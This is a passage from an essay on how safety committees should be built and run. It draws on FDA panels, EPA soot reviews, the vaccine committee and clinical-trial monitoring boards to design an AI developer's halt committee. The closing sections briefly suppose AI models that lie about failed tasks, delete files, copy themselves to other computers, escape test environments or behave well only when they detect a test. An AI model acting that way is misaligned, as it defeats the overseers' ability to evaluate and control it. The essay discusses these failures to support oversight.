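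Speakers with a conflict were 11% more likely to support the drug. If that is a simple ratio, about 87% of them supported approval, compared with about 78% of the others. If speakers with conflicts had supported approval at the same rate as the others, total support would have been 78% instead of 82%. Disclosed conflicts therefore explain little of the imbalance. The true effect may be larger, because the FDA encourages speakers to disclose conflicts but does not require it. Gentilini and colleagues found larger effects in earlier studies, where a conflict multiplied the odds of favourable testimony by between 3.0 and 6.1, compared with the multiple of about 1.8 that these figures imply.

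Many of the conflicts are also fairly innocuous. Of the patients and family members, 44% disclosed a conflict, most often for travel. Rand pointed out that few patients can afford to travel to the FDA's headquarters in Maryland on a weekday, so the company pays for the flight.

The imbalance probably comes more from who wants to speak. Among speakers who had used the drug or had a family member who had, 99% supported approval. People usually get a drug before approval by joining a clinical trial, and someone who left the trial because of side effects has less reason to campaign for it. When almost every speaker in a group supports every drug, another favourable speech from that group is very weak evidence that a particular drug is good.

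Public health advocates from organisations that do not represent a particular disease gave 13% of the testimonies but accounted for roughly 85% of the opposition. Of these advocates, 72% opposed approval, compared with about 2% of the other speakers. If a handful of organisations such as Public Citizen stopped attending, the panels would hear hardly any objections from the public.

None of this shows that testimony changed any votes, and the researchers did not design their study to find out. A good drug will attract both praise and favourable votes, so a correlation between them would not prove much. Panel members also see the trial data, the FDA's analysis and the company's presentation. A committee could measure a hearing's influence directly by recording its members' private estimates before and after. Rand's team has begun interviewing panel members about what they learn from patients,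 which should help, although people are not always good at judging what influenced them.

### Two reviews of the same air-pollution evidence

Industry representatives on FDA drug panels cannot vote on the drug, so evidence about industry votes has to come from elsewhere. The best-known possible source is a review of soot by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but that case is mainly about who chose the members.

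The EPA limits the amount of fine particles in outdoor air because breathing them damages the heart and lungs. The seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee advises the agency on whether the limits are strict enough. Seven people can't cover all the relevant science, so the agency used to add a larger panel of specialists for each review.

In October 2017 the EPA barred anyone who held one of its research grants from serving on its advisory committees. The agency said the rule was meant to prevent conflicts of interest, but it exempted state, local and tribal agencies and placed no similar limit on researchers funded by industry. University scientists with EPA grants had to give up either the grant or their committee seat. A federal court struck down the rule in 2020, after the EPA's air-quality committee had finished most of its work on particle pollution.

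The EPA dismissed its panel of air-pollution specialists in October 2018. Friedman (2018), in *E.P.A. to Disband a Key Scientific Review Panel on Air Pollution*, reported that officials declined to explain why. Most accounts put the panel at 20 members, though UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Gillings School faculty member joins other experts in independent review* (2019) gives 26. The review passed to the seven-member committee, whose membership the agency had also changed. Goldman (2018), in *EPA Would Put Clean Air at Risk by Disbanding Science Review Panel*, objected that the agency had removed qualified, independent experts from the committee.

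Four of the seven members worked for state or county agencies in Georgia, Texas, Utah and Alabama. One worked for the US Army Corps of Engineers, and another was a lung specialist at the University of Rochester. The chair, Tony Cox, ran a consultancy in Denver and had done research funded by the oil industry's trade association. None was an epidemiologist, although much of the evidence came from epidemiology.

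After reviewing the EPA's 1,881-page draft summary of the science, the committee told the agency in April 2019 that seven people were too few for such a complex review, according to NC State University. It asked the EPA to bring back the old panel or appoint a similar one. The EPA instead provided a group of consultants who could answer written questions.

The dismissed specialists continued their review without the agency. In December 2018, former members of the CASAC Particulate Matter Review Panel (2018) sent the committee eight findings and 44 recommendations, and 17 of them sent another letter the following March. On 10 October 2019, a year after their dismissal, they met in public as an independent panel of 20, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. They used the same EPA drafts as the official committee, which met later that month.

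| Limit on fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | Official committee of seven | Independent panel of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual average, then 12 | Divided between keeping it and agreeing with EPA staff that it might be too weak | Lower it to between 8 and 10 |
| 24-hour average, then 35 | Keep it | Lower it to between 25 and 30 |

*Air Pollution Experts Say Current Standards Must Be Strengthened* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019) presented the panel's letter as a consensus. The EPA kept both limits unchanged in December 2020. The official committee was divided on the annual limit, so its advice gave the agency no clear reason to depart from the default of leaving that limit in place.

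### Why the two groups disagreed

The two groups had nearly the same evidence, so the difference must come mostly from their members and how they worked. Real politics is unlikely to provide anything much closer to an experiment on committee membership, but the groups differed in several ways at once.

One was the standard of proof. Cox and some of his colleagues doubted that studies linking particles to deaths showed causation, and wanted stronger evidence before tightening the limit. The independent panel thought the combined evidence was already strong enough. Two groups can disagree in this way even if both are honest and read every study correctly. In terms of the earlier calculations, the two groups may have had different thresholds for acting as well as different estimates of the danger.

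The groups also differed in expertise, and the official committee's request for help is strong evidence that this difference mattered. A developer that cut an AI committee's outside advisers would create a similar problem even if it kept the same voting members.

The independent panel may have had its own biases. Its members had lost their positions and might have wanted to prove the agency wrong, and their host was campaigning against the agency's decision. They had also corresponded for a year, so their agreement was weaker evidence than 20 separate opinions. But the panel's conclusion is harder to dismiss as a grievance because the EPA's own staff, who had none of these motives, also concluded that the evidence called the annual limit into question.

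Only the chair had a notable history of industry funding, and most of his colleagues were government employees, so the episode does not show how industry votes affect a committee. The EPA could get a committee less inclined to tighten the limits without giving companies a seat, by choosing members who wanted more proof. The grant rule made it easier to leave out many of the people who would have disagreed.

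### Resets in 2021 and 2025

The next administration used the same power in the other direction. In March 2021 the EPA's administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed every member of the committee. He appointed new members that June, restored a specialist panel and reopened the decision on particles.

The new committee reported in March 2022. All seven members agreed that the annual limit was too weak. A majority recommended 8 to 10, the range the independent panel had chosen, and a minority preferred 10 to 11. In February 2024 the EPA set the annual limit at 9. It left the 24-hour limit at 35, although most of the committee had wanted to lower that too.

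This supports the independent panel's view but is not a clean replication, because the new chair, Lianne Sheppard, and another member, Judith Chow, had belonged to that panel, and the EPA had added newer studies to the evidence. It is more telling that two members of the 2019 committee, James Boylan and Mark Frampton, also served on the new one and joined its unanimous view of the annual limit. New colleagues, specialist help and better evidence could all have influenced them.

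In January 2025 the next administration dismissed the whole committee again, and that November the EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the 2024 soot limit. Over these years the committee's membership changed with the administration, so a company that opposed a soot limit had more to gain from a new EPA administrator than from a seat on the committee.

### The vaccine committee

The clearest case of an appointing official changing a committee's results is the US government's vaccine advisory committee, though it involved no industry seats. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members and accused most of them of having taken substantial funding from drug companies. But the share of members with conflicts had already fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, according to an analysis that PharmaVoice cites. RAPS noted that some of the replacements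 had a history of questioning COVID-19 policies. The new committee voted to weaken the recommendations for COVID-19 vaccines and for hepatitis B vaccines for newborns. In March 2026 a federal judge set aside its votes and blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The judge found that Kennedy had ignored a legal requirement for balance and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people.

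The administration appealed the order blocking the appointees but not the decision that undid the committee's votes. At a hearing in October, one of the appeal judges complained that the order lacked an explanation of why blocking them was legally justified. By then the committee had not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The administration said the committee lacked the quorum to issue recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines. If a similar dispute left an AI committee without enough members to act, the default rule would determine what happened to every model waiting for review.

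The doctors' groups that sued could cite a requirement in federal law, and the committee's votes were public. Someone who thought a developer had packed its safety committee might have no such requirement to cite and no access to the committee's votes.

### The case for industry members

People usually defend industry seats on the grounds that companies know the technology, know what is feasible, and are more likely to accept a decision they helped make.

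The best of these arguments is that a company's scientists may understand a product better than anyone else. The FDA's 2025 policy makes an exception for expertise that only a company employee has. This is a reason to hear from company scientists, but it doesn't justify giving them a vote. The FDA gets most of the benefit by having the drug's maker present its data and answer questions, then leaving the decision to other people.

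Practical knowledge matters more when a committee is choosing between remedies than when it is only deciding whether something is dangerous. Someone who has run large training jobs can say whether a proposed safeguard would take two days or two months, which affects how much harm a false halt does. For particle pollution, the law separates the judgment of danger from the choice of remedy by forbidding the EPA to consider cost when it sets the health limit. An AI committee could do the same by asking members to estimate the danger before anyone tells them what a delay would cost.

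The air-pollution reviews offer little support for the argument from acceptance. Environmental groups and several states sued over the 2020 decision to keep the limits, and industry groups and other states sued over the stricter 2024 limit. Cox sued over his 2021 dismissal, arguing partly that the new committee had nobody affiliated with industry, and the courts did not reinstate him. Each side objected most to the committee it thought the other side had chosen, so one industry seat would probably not have satisfied either. The muted reaction to the FDA's new policy also suggests that drug companies never much valued their non-voting seats.

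### An industry seat on a developer's own committee

All of these panels belong to government agencies, and industry must ask to be heard as an outside party. On OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, three of the five members are also directors of the company, which is comparable to a drug's maker holding a majority on the FDA panel that reviews it.

The FDA's legal test would exclude all three from an industry seat because the decision directly affects the company they direct. On the company's own board, the committee's two outsiders, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are the ones who can speak but not vote.

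A developer that wanted a genuine industry representative could invite someone from a rival company. That person would know a lot about frontier models and have less reason to be lenient with the developer's. But the rival might gain from a false halt, and might learn secrets worth more to it than the delay. The FDA's conditions on access to trade secrets address a milder version of this problem. An engineer who has recently left the industry, or who works on large computer systems in another field, would be a safer choice.

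The developer's staff would serve better as witnesses than as members. They could present the test results, answer questions and leave before the committee discusses its decision. If they stayed, they would influence the discussion. An employee who attended every meeting would also learn which members are likely to vote for a halt, and could tell managers who want those members replaced.

The committee should also consider whose views it isn't hearing. The early customers a developer would naturally invite are as likely to be enthusiastic as patients who did well in a drug trial. The FDA's hearings include serious opposition mainly because a few organisations make a point of attending. The public can't attend a company's private meeting, so someone would have to invite the critics. The committee could ask a researcher who opposes the release, or an outside evaluator, to argue against it each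 time, and should choose that person itself rather than leave the choice to management.

How much any of this achieves depends on who can change the membership. The FDA commissioner can appoint temporary voting members to the gastrointestinal panel at his discretion, and the panel needs only two regular voting members. If a developer could do the same to the committee of five, it could add two people who always vote for release, without dismissing anyone. A halt would then need four of seven votes, and the committee would stop 52.8% of dangerous models instead of 83.7%.

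FDA panel members also serve at the commissioner's discretion, and one ground for removing them early is "demonstrated bias" that prevents objective advice. Under a similar rule at an AI company, a manager could call anyone who had voted for two halts in a row biased. OpenAI's duty to tell California's attorney general about changes to the committee's authority might not cover replacing its members, because the committee's formal authority would stay the same.

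Fixed, staggered terms would make it harder to replace a whole committee at once, as happened at the EPA and to the vaccine advisers. A developer could also agree not to add or remove members while a model is under review, and let someone outside the company decide whether there is good cause for a dismissal. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives outsiders some appointing power, though over the company's board rather than a committee of this kind. Such protections also make a poor member harder to remove, which is a drawback on a committee of five. Requiring a regulator to approve each early dismissal could allow the worst members to be removed without letting management punish members for their votes.

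## Boards that stop clinical trials

The sponsors of clinical trials (the companies or public bodies responsible for them) have long appointed small committees that can recommend stopping their trials. A trial that puts patients at risk of death or serious illness normally has one, called a data monitoring committee or a data and safety monitoring board. Its members see the results while the trial is still running. Of all the groups compared here, these boards are the most similar to a committee that halts an AI model partway through development, because they act on incomplete evidence while the possible harm continues.

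### How a monitoring board works

In 1967 advisers to the US National Institutes of Health recommended that formal committees review a trial's results as they came in, because they thought the people running a trial could not be fully objective about early signs of trouble. The most recent official advice is the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft meant to replace guidance from 2006. It is not yet final, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*.

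A board usually has three to nine outside experts and meets once or twice a year, according to *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of University of Washington lecture slides. Most members are doctors who know the disease, and at least one is a statistician. The sponsor usually appoints them, much as an AI developer appoints its own committee. The FDA recommends that members have no other role in the trial and, apart from their pay for serving, no current financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors.

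The agency also considers people with strong views about the treatment usually unsuitable. In AI safety, that rule would exclude many of the best-informed candidates.

Before anyone looks at the results, the board and the sponsor agree on a charter that covers the meeting schedule, the data members will see, and the quorum, including which kinds of expert must attend. An AI committee could likewise require a misalignment specialist to be present for any vote on misalignment. The charter should also cover how members join and leave, and the FDA wants sponsors to explain membership changes to the agency.

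The sponsor's staff can attend the open part of a board meeting, which covers practical matters such as recruitment and missing data. In the closed part, the board members and the statistician who prepared the analysis compare the results of the treatment groups. The sponsor and the trial's doctors normally do not see this comparison while the trial is running, so the board knows more than the sponsor about the results that matter most. OpenAI's committee knows less than the company does, because it depends largely on briefings from company leaders.

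The sponsor makes the final decision about whether to stop a trial, but the University of Washington notes that sponsors almost always accept a board's recommendation. One likely reason is that a sponsor who ignored a warning would have to answer to regulators if more patients died. OpenAI's committee has more formal power over releases than a monitoring board has over a trial.

### Votes, consensus and disagreement

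Charters are hard to obtain, so outsiders know little about how boards reach decisions. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines 13, many of them from COVID-19 trials and three from court records, and compares them with a model charter that a research group called DAMOCLES published in 2005. DAMOCLES wanted boards to reach consensus where possible, and to vote only after a full discussion and as a step towards consensus.

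Five of the 13 charters followed roughly this approach, with a vote as the fallback. Three relied on voting, and four had no information on how the board would decide. The sample is too small and haphazard to show what is typical, but it shows that sponsors can set up a board without settling its voting rule, as OpenAI may have done.

Deciding by consensus is less risky for a monitoring board than for a committee that votes once, because board members who disagree can ask for more data and meet again in a month, much like the divided committee in the earlier example that runs fresh tests. But the trial continues in the meantime, so the members who are less worried get the outcome they prefer until the board agrees.

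Only two of the charters covered disputes between the board and the people running the trial. One provided for an outside arbitrator. The other allowed the board to disband but barred its members from publicly announcing what they had recommended. An AI developer that copied the second arrangement could lose its whole safety committee without the public learning why.

### Why early results need stronger evidence

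The more often a board checks a trial's results, the more likely it is to be misled by chance. Researchers commonly call a difference between two groups significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. According to the University of Washington, a board that applies this test at five evenly spaced looks, and stops the trial the first time the results pass, will stop 14.2% of trials in which the treatment has no effect, and 19.3% with ten looks.

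In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a stopping boundary that keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. It uses the z-score, which is the observed difference divided by the size of a typical chance fluctuation. With five planned looks at the data, the board stops the trial at look i if the z-score reaches 4.562 divided by the square root of i.

In a hypothetical trial, half the patients get a drug and half get a placebo, and the board reviews the results after every 40 deaths, up to a total of 200. If the drug has no effect, each death is equally likely in either group. The z-score is then roughly the difference in deaths between the groups divided by the square root of all deaths so far. The next table combines the z-scores with the equivalent probabilities from Skovlund's *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials* (1998), and adds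 the number of deaths that would reach the boundary.

| Look | Deaths so far | z-score needed | Probability of such a result if the drug has no effect | Smallest split that stops the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 35–5 |
| 2 | 80 | 3.23 | 0.13% | 55–25 |
| 3 | 120 | 2.63 | 0.85% | 75–45 |
| 4 | 160 | 2.28 | 2.3% | 95–65 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.04 | 4.2% | 115–85 |

The gap is 30 deaths in every row, which is overwhelming among the first 40 deaths but only just convincing among 200. Under the ordinary 5% test, a split of 27–13 would have stopped the trial at the first look.

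Early trends sometimes reverse. *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999) describes a trial of the drug atenolol after heart attacks. Early on, more patients died on atenolol than without it, and the difference just reached ordinary statistical significance. The board let the trial continue, and atenolol turned out to reduce deaths by 15% among the trial's 16,000 patients. In a trial of hormone therapy, the treated women had 1.8 times the other women's risk of heart disease after one year, but about the same risk after four years.

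Other boundaries are less strict at the start. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look, which makes an early stop easier but requires a larger trial. Skovlund applied both rules to the data from a finished breast cancer trial of 350 patients. With three planned looks at the same data, Pocock's rule would have stopped the trial after four years and O'Brien and Fleming's after seven.

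### A lower bar for harm

A board can require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, and the FDA considers this usually appropriate. DeMets and colleagues describe a trial of metoprolol for heart failure in which the board needed a z-score of 3.5 to stop early for benefit. To stop for harm, it needed 2.6 at first and 2.3 by the end. In the 200-death example, stopping at the first look would take a split of 32–8 in the drug's favour, but only 29–11 against it.

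A board should need less evidence to stop a trial when wrongly continuing is worse than wrongly stopping, just as a committee should need fewer votes. For example, doctors did not yet recommend metoprolol for heart failure, partly because they feared it might be harmful, so they had little to lose by abandoning it.

When a drug is already popular, a board may want more evidence of harm, because weak evidence will not change what doctors prescribe. Vesnarinone, another heart-failure drug, had done so well in a small trial that patients and cardiologists were eager for it. In the larger trial that followed, the board continued well after a benefit had become very unlikely, and 292 patients died on the higher dose compared with 242 on placebo. Continuing gave clear evidence of harm, but it kept patients on a drug the board had reason to doubt. This argument for waiting is much weaker in AI,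 because a developer can withdraw its own model without persuading thousands of doctors.

Boards also treat stopping boundaries as guidelines. One board stopped a trial of beta-carotene, a vitamin supplement, before the results met its stopping criteria, because a Finnish trial had found a similar increase in lung cancer. An AI committee could likewise consider bad results from a rival's similar model, if developers shared them. Only one of the 13 trial board charters that Eckstein and colleagues studied expressly let a board share interim data with similar trials.

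### The arrhythmia trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine save lives after a heart attack. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs suppress these extra beats, so many heart specialists already believed they would save lives. Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide by 1989, according to Maloney (1989), *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

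*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes how the trial's board handled the results. The board first met in March 1987, three months before the first patient enrolled. The researchers had planned to test only whether the drugs helped. The board added a boundary for harm, as strict as the one for benefit, and called it advisory so that members could still use their judgement.

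In September 1988 the board saw its first results. To stay objective, members had chosen to see the groups labeled only as X and Y. Three of 576 patients in group X had died suddenly, compared with 19 of 571 in group Y. If the drugs made no difference, chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 1,200 trials. This difference crossed the boundary for harm, but the board thought 22 deaths were too few, since they were only about 5% of the number the researchers expected by the end of the trial. It made no recommendation, did not ask which group was taking the drugs, and planned to meet again in six months.

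The board's data in September were out of date, so its decision to continue the trial is more defensible than it looks. Once late reports from the clinics had arrived, the count for the same period was 10 against 22, which would not have crossed the boundary. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in about one trial in 20. If the board had stopped the trial in September, its evidence for stopping would have weakened soon afterwards.

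A blinded board, however, does not know which group is taking the drug, so it cannot act sooner on harm than on benefit.

Staff at the trial's coordinating centre kept checking the data every month, and in late January 1989 they warned the sponsor, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, that the gap had widened. On a conference call on 2 March, the board learned which group was taking the drugs and asked staff to verify the treatment codes and search every clinic for unreported deaths. By the board's April meeting, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The board recommended stopping both drugs and told the sponsor the same day.

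The board let moricizine continue because few patients had taken it and the early results slightly favoured it, but recommended redesigning the trial. Until then, every patient had taken an active drug in the opening phase, so nobody could tell whether starting treatment was dangerous. The new design gave some patients a placebo for the first two weeks. By July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine and three on placebo had died suddenly during those weeks, and the board recommended stopping that drug too. A committee that lacks the evidence for a halt can similarly insist on a test that would reveal any harm.

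### The VIGOR trial of Vioxx

The VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, mainly to test whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach. In late 1999 its monitoring board saw more heart problems among the patients taking Vioxx but let the trial continue. By the end, heart attacks were about five times as common on Vioxx as on naproxen.

The evidence was harder to interpret than in the arrhythmia trial because VIGOR had no placebo group. Vioxx might have been damaging the heart, naproxen might have been protecting it, or both. Curt Furberg, a specialist in clinical trials, later objected that there was no good evidence that naproxen protected the heart. Whichever explanation was right, the patients on Vioxx were having more heart problems than they would have had on naproxen, and the board had to weigh that against any benefit to their stomachs.

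The board also had no settled plan for analysing heart problems. According to NPR's *Timeline* (2007), Merck resisted drawing one up in January 2000 because it wanted to wait and combine the results with those of other Vioxx studies. The board's chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, pushed for an immediate analysis. In February he and Merck agreed to count only the heart problems reported by the 10th of that month, at least a month before the last patient left the trial. Thomas Schnitzer, a researcher then working for a company that had a deal with Merck, told Pharm Exec that the board itself chose the cut-off date. The date mattered because the published results omitted three heart attacks, and the New England Journal of Medicine later criticised the study for the omission.

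On 7 February Weinblatt disclosed that he and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck shares, and on 15 February he agreed to a new consulting contract with the company. He has said he always used his "independent medical judgment". Nothing in this record shows that these financial ties affected the board's decision, and he pushed for a faster analysis than Merck wanted, which is some evidence that they did not. But a chair with these ties would not meet the standard in the FDA's draft, and a board without them would have been easier to trust.

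Merck's board commissioned a review that cost the company about $21 million and concluded that its executives had not knowingly endangered patients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*. The review covered how managers developed and sold Vioxx, so it does not show whether the monitoring board was right.

Stopping VIGOR in December 1999 would have shortened it by only about three months, because it ended in March 2000. Much of the harm probably came after the trial. The FDA received the results in June 2000, but the warning on the label did not change until April 2002, and Merck sold the drug until 2004. Even then, a panel of FDA advisers narrowly voted to let it return to the market. An early stop might have alarmed doctors sooner, but a monitoring board has no control over what happens after its trial ends.

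### Triggers agreed in advance

The arrhythmia board had a boundary for harm before it had any data. In VIGOR, the board's chair was still negotiating with the sponsor, Merck, over how to analyse heart problems when the trial was almost finished, and by then Merck could guess from the request for an analysis that something was wrong. An AI committee can avoid this problem by agreeing with the developer, before training or testing starts, on which results will trigger a halt.

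The triggers should depend on the kind of evidence. The FDA explains that one case is sometimes enough to identify a drug as the cause of a reaction, if the reaction is distinctive and rarely has another explanation. But many heart attacks in older patients would happen without the drug, so a board has to compare rates between groups. An AI model that breaks out of its test environment is like the distinctive reaction, so a single incident is enough for the automatic stop suggested earlier. If the concern is that a model misreports its work slightly too often, the committee has to count the cases, compare the rate with a baseline, and decide how large a difference justifies a stop.

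It should also fix the number of tests. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, and any failure triggers a halt, the committee will stop 64% of safe models. Retesting lets dangerous models through. If a dangerous model fails a test 80% of the time and the developer may retry until it passes, 67% of such models will pass within five attempts.

Monitoring boards meet too rarely to oversee short trials. If a sponsor still needs a board for a short trial, the FDA suggests building in pauses, such as before each dose increase. An AI developer could similarly pause before giving a model internet access, letting all staff use it, and releasing it to the public. The default would then be a halt until the committee had reviewed the latest results, whereas a clinical trial normally continues unless its board objects.

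AI committees can also reasonably act on weaker early evidence than O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires. DeMets and colleagues point out that researchers rarely get a second chance to test a treatment after stopping its trial by mistake, because the treatment's reputation may never recover. But a short pause in AI training can be undone, which is also why a single committee member might be allowed to impose one.

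A monitoring board has an independent statistician who works with the raw data and has no say in how the sponsor runs the trial. An AI committee's equivalent would be its own analyst, who could search test logs and read transcripts without going through management. The analyst would need current data as well as full access, because late reports changed the results so much in the arrhythmia trial.

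A monitoring board also decides a fairly narrow question. Its members decide whether the trial should continue until they next meet, while regulators decide whether the drug can be sold. An AI committee would similarly find it much easier to decide whether an evaluation can run for another week than whether the model is safe, and members who disagree about the long-term risks of AI may still agree on the first question.

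### Where the comparison fails

Stopping boundaries work because a trial has a control group. A developer cannot compare the world with its new model to an otherwise identical world without it. It can give the same tasks to an earlier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but an earlier model is not a neutral baseline, just as naproxen was not a neutral baseline for Vioxx.

Boundaries also need events that members can count. Each death counts equally in the z-score, but an AI model might lie about a failed task, delete a file or copy itself to another computer, and adding these together would make little sense. Drug trials partly solve this problem for less clear-cut outcomes by having a separate committee, which does not know who received which treatment, decide whether each case meets the definition. An AI developer could similarly ask outside reviewers to classify incidents without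 telling them which model was responsible. The reviewers would still have to decide how serious a small lie is compared with a model copying itself to another computer.

Even a well-defined count can measure the wrong thing. Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats, which was the result doctors looked for, but they still killed patients. Scores on alignment tests might be just as poor a guide to what a model does in use. Unlike a drug, a model can also sometimes detect that it is being tested. Adding patients to a trial brings its estimate closer to the drug's true effect, but if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, adding tests will just make the committee more confident in the wrong answer.

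Finally, the most serious failures may be too rare to show up in tests. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents per million tasks, even if it acts the same in tests as in use. The arrhythmia board could wait for deaths to accumulate because each one affected a single patient. A committee worried that a model might escape its developer's control cannot wait for a second case, so it has to rely on warning signs much less serious than an escape.
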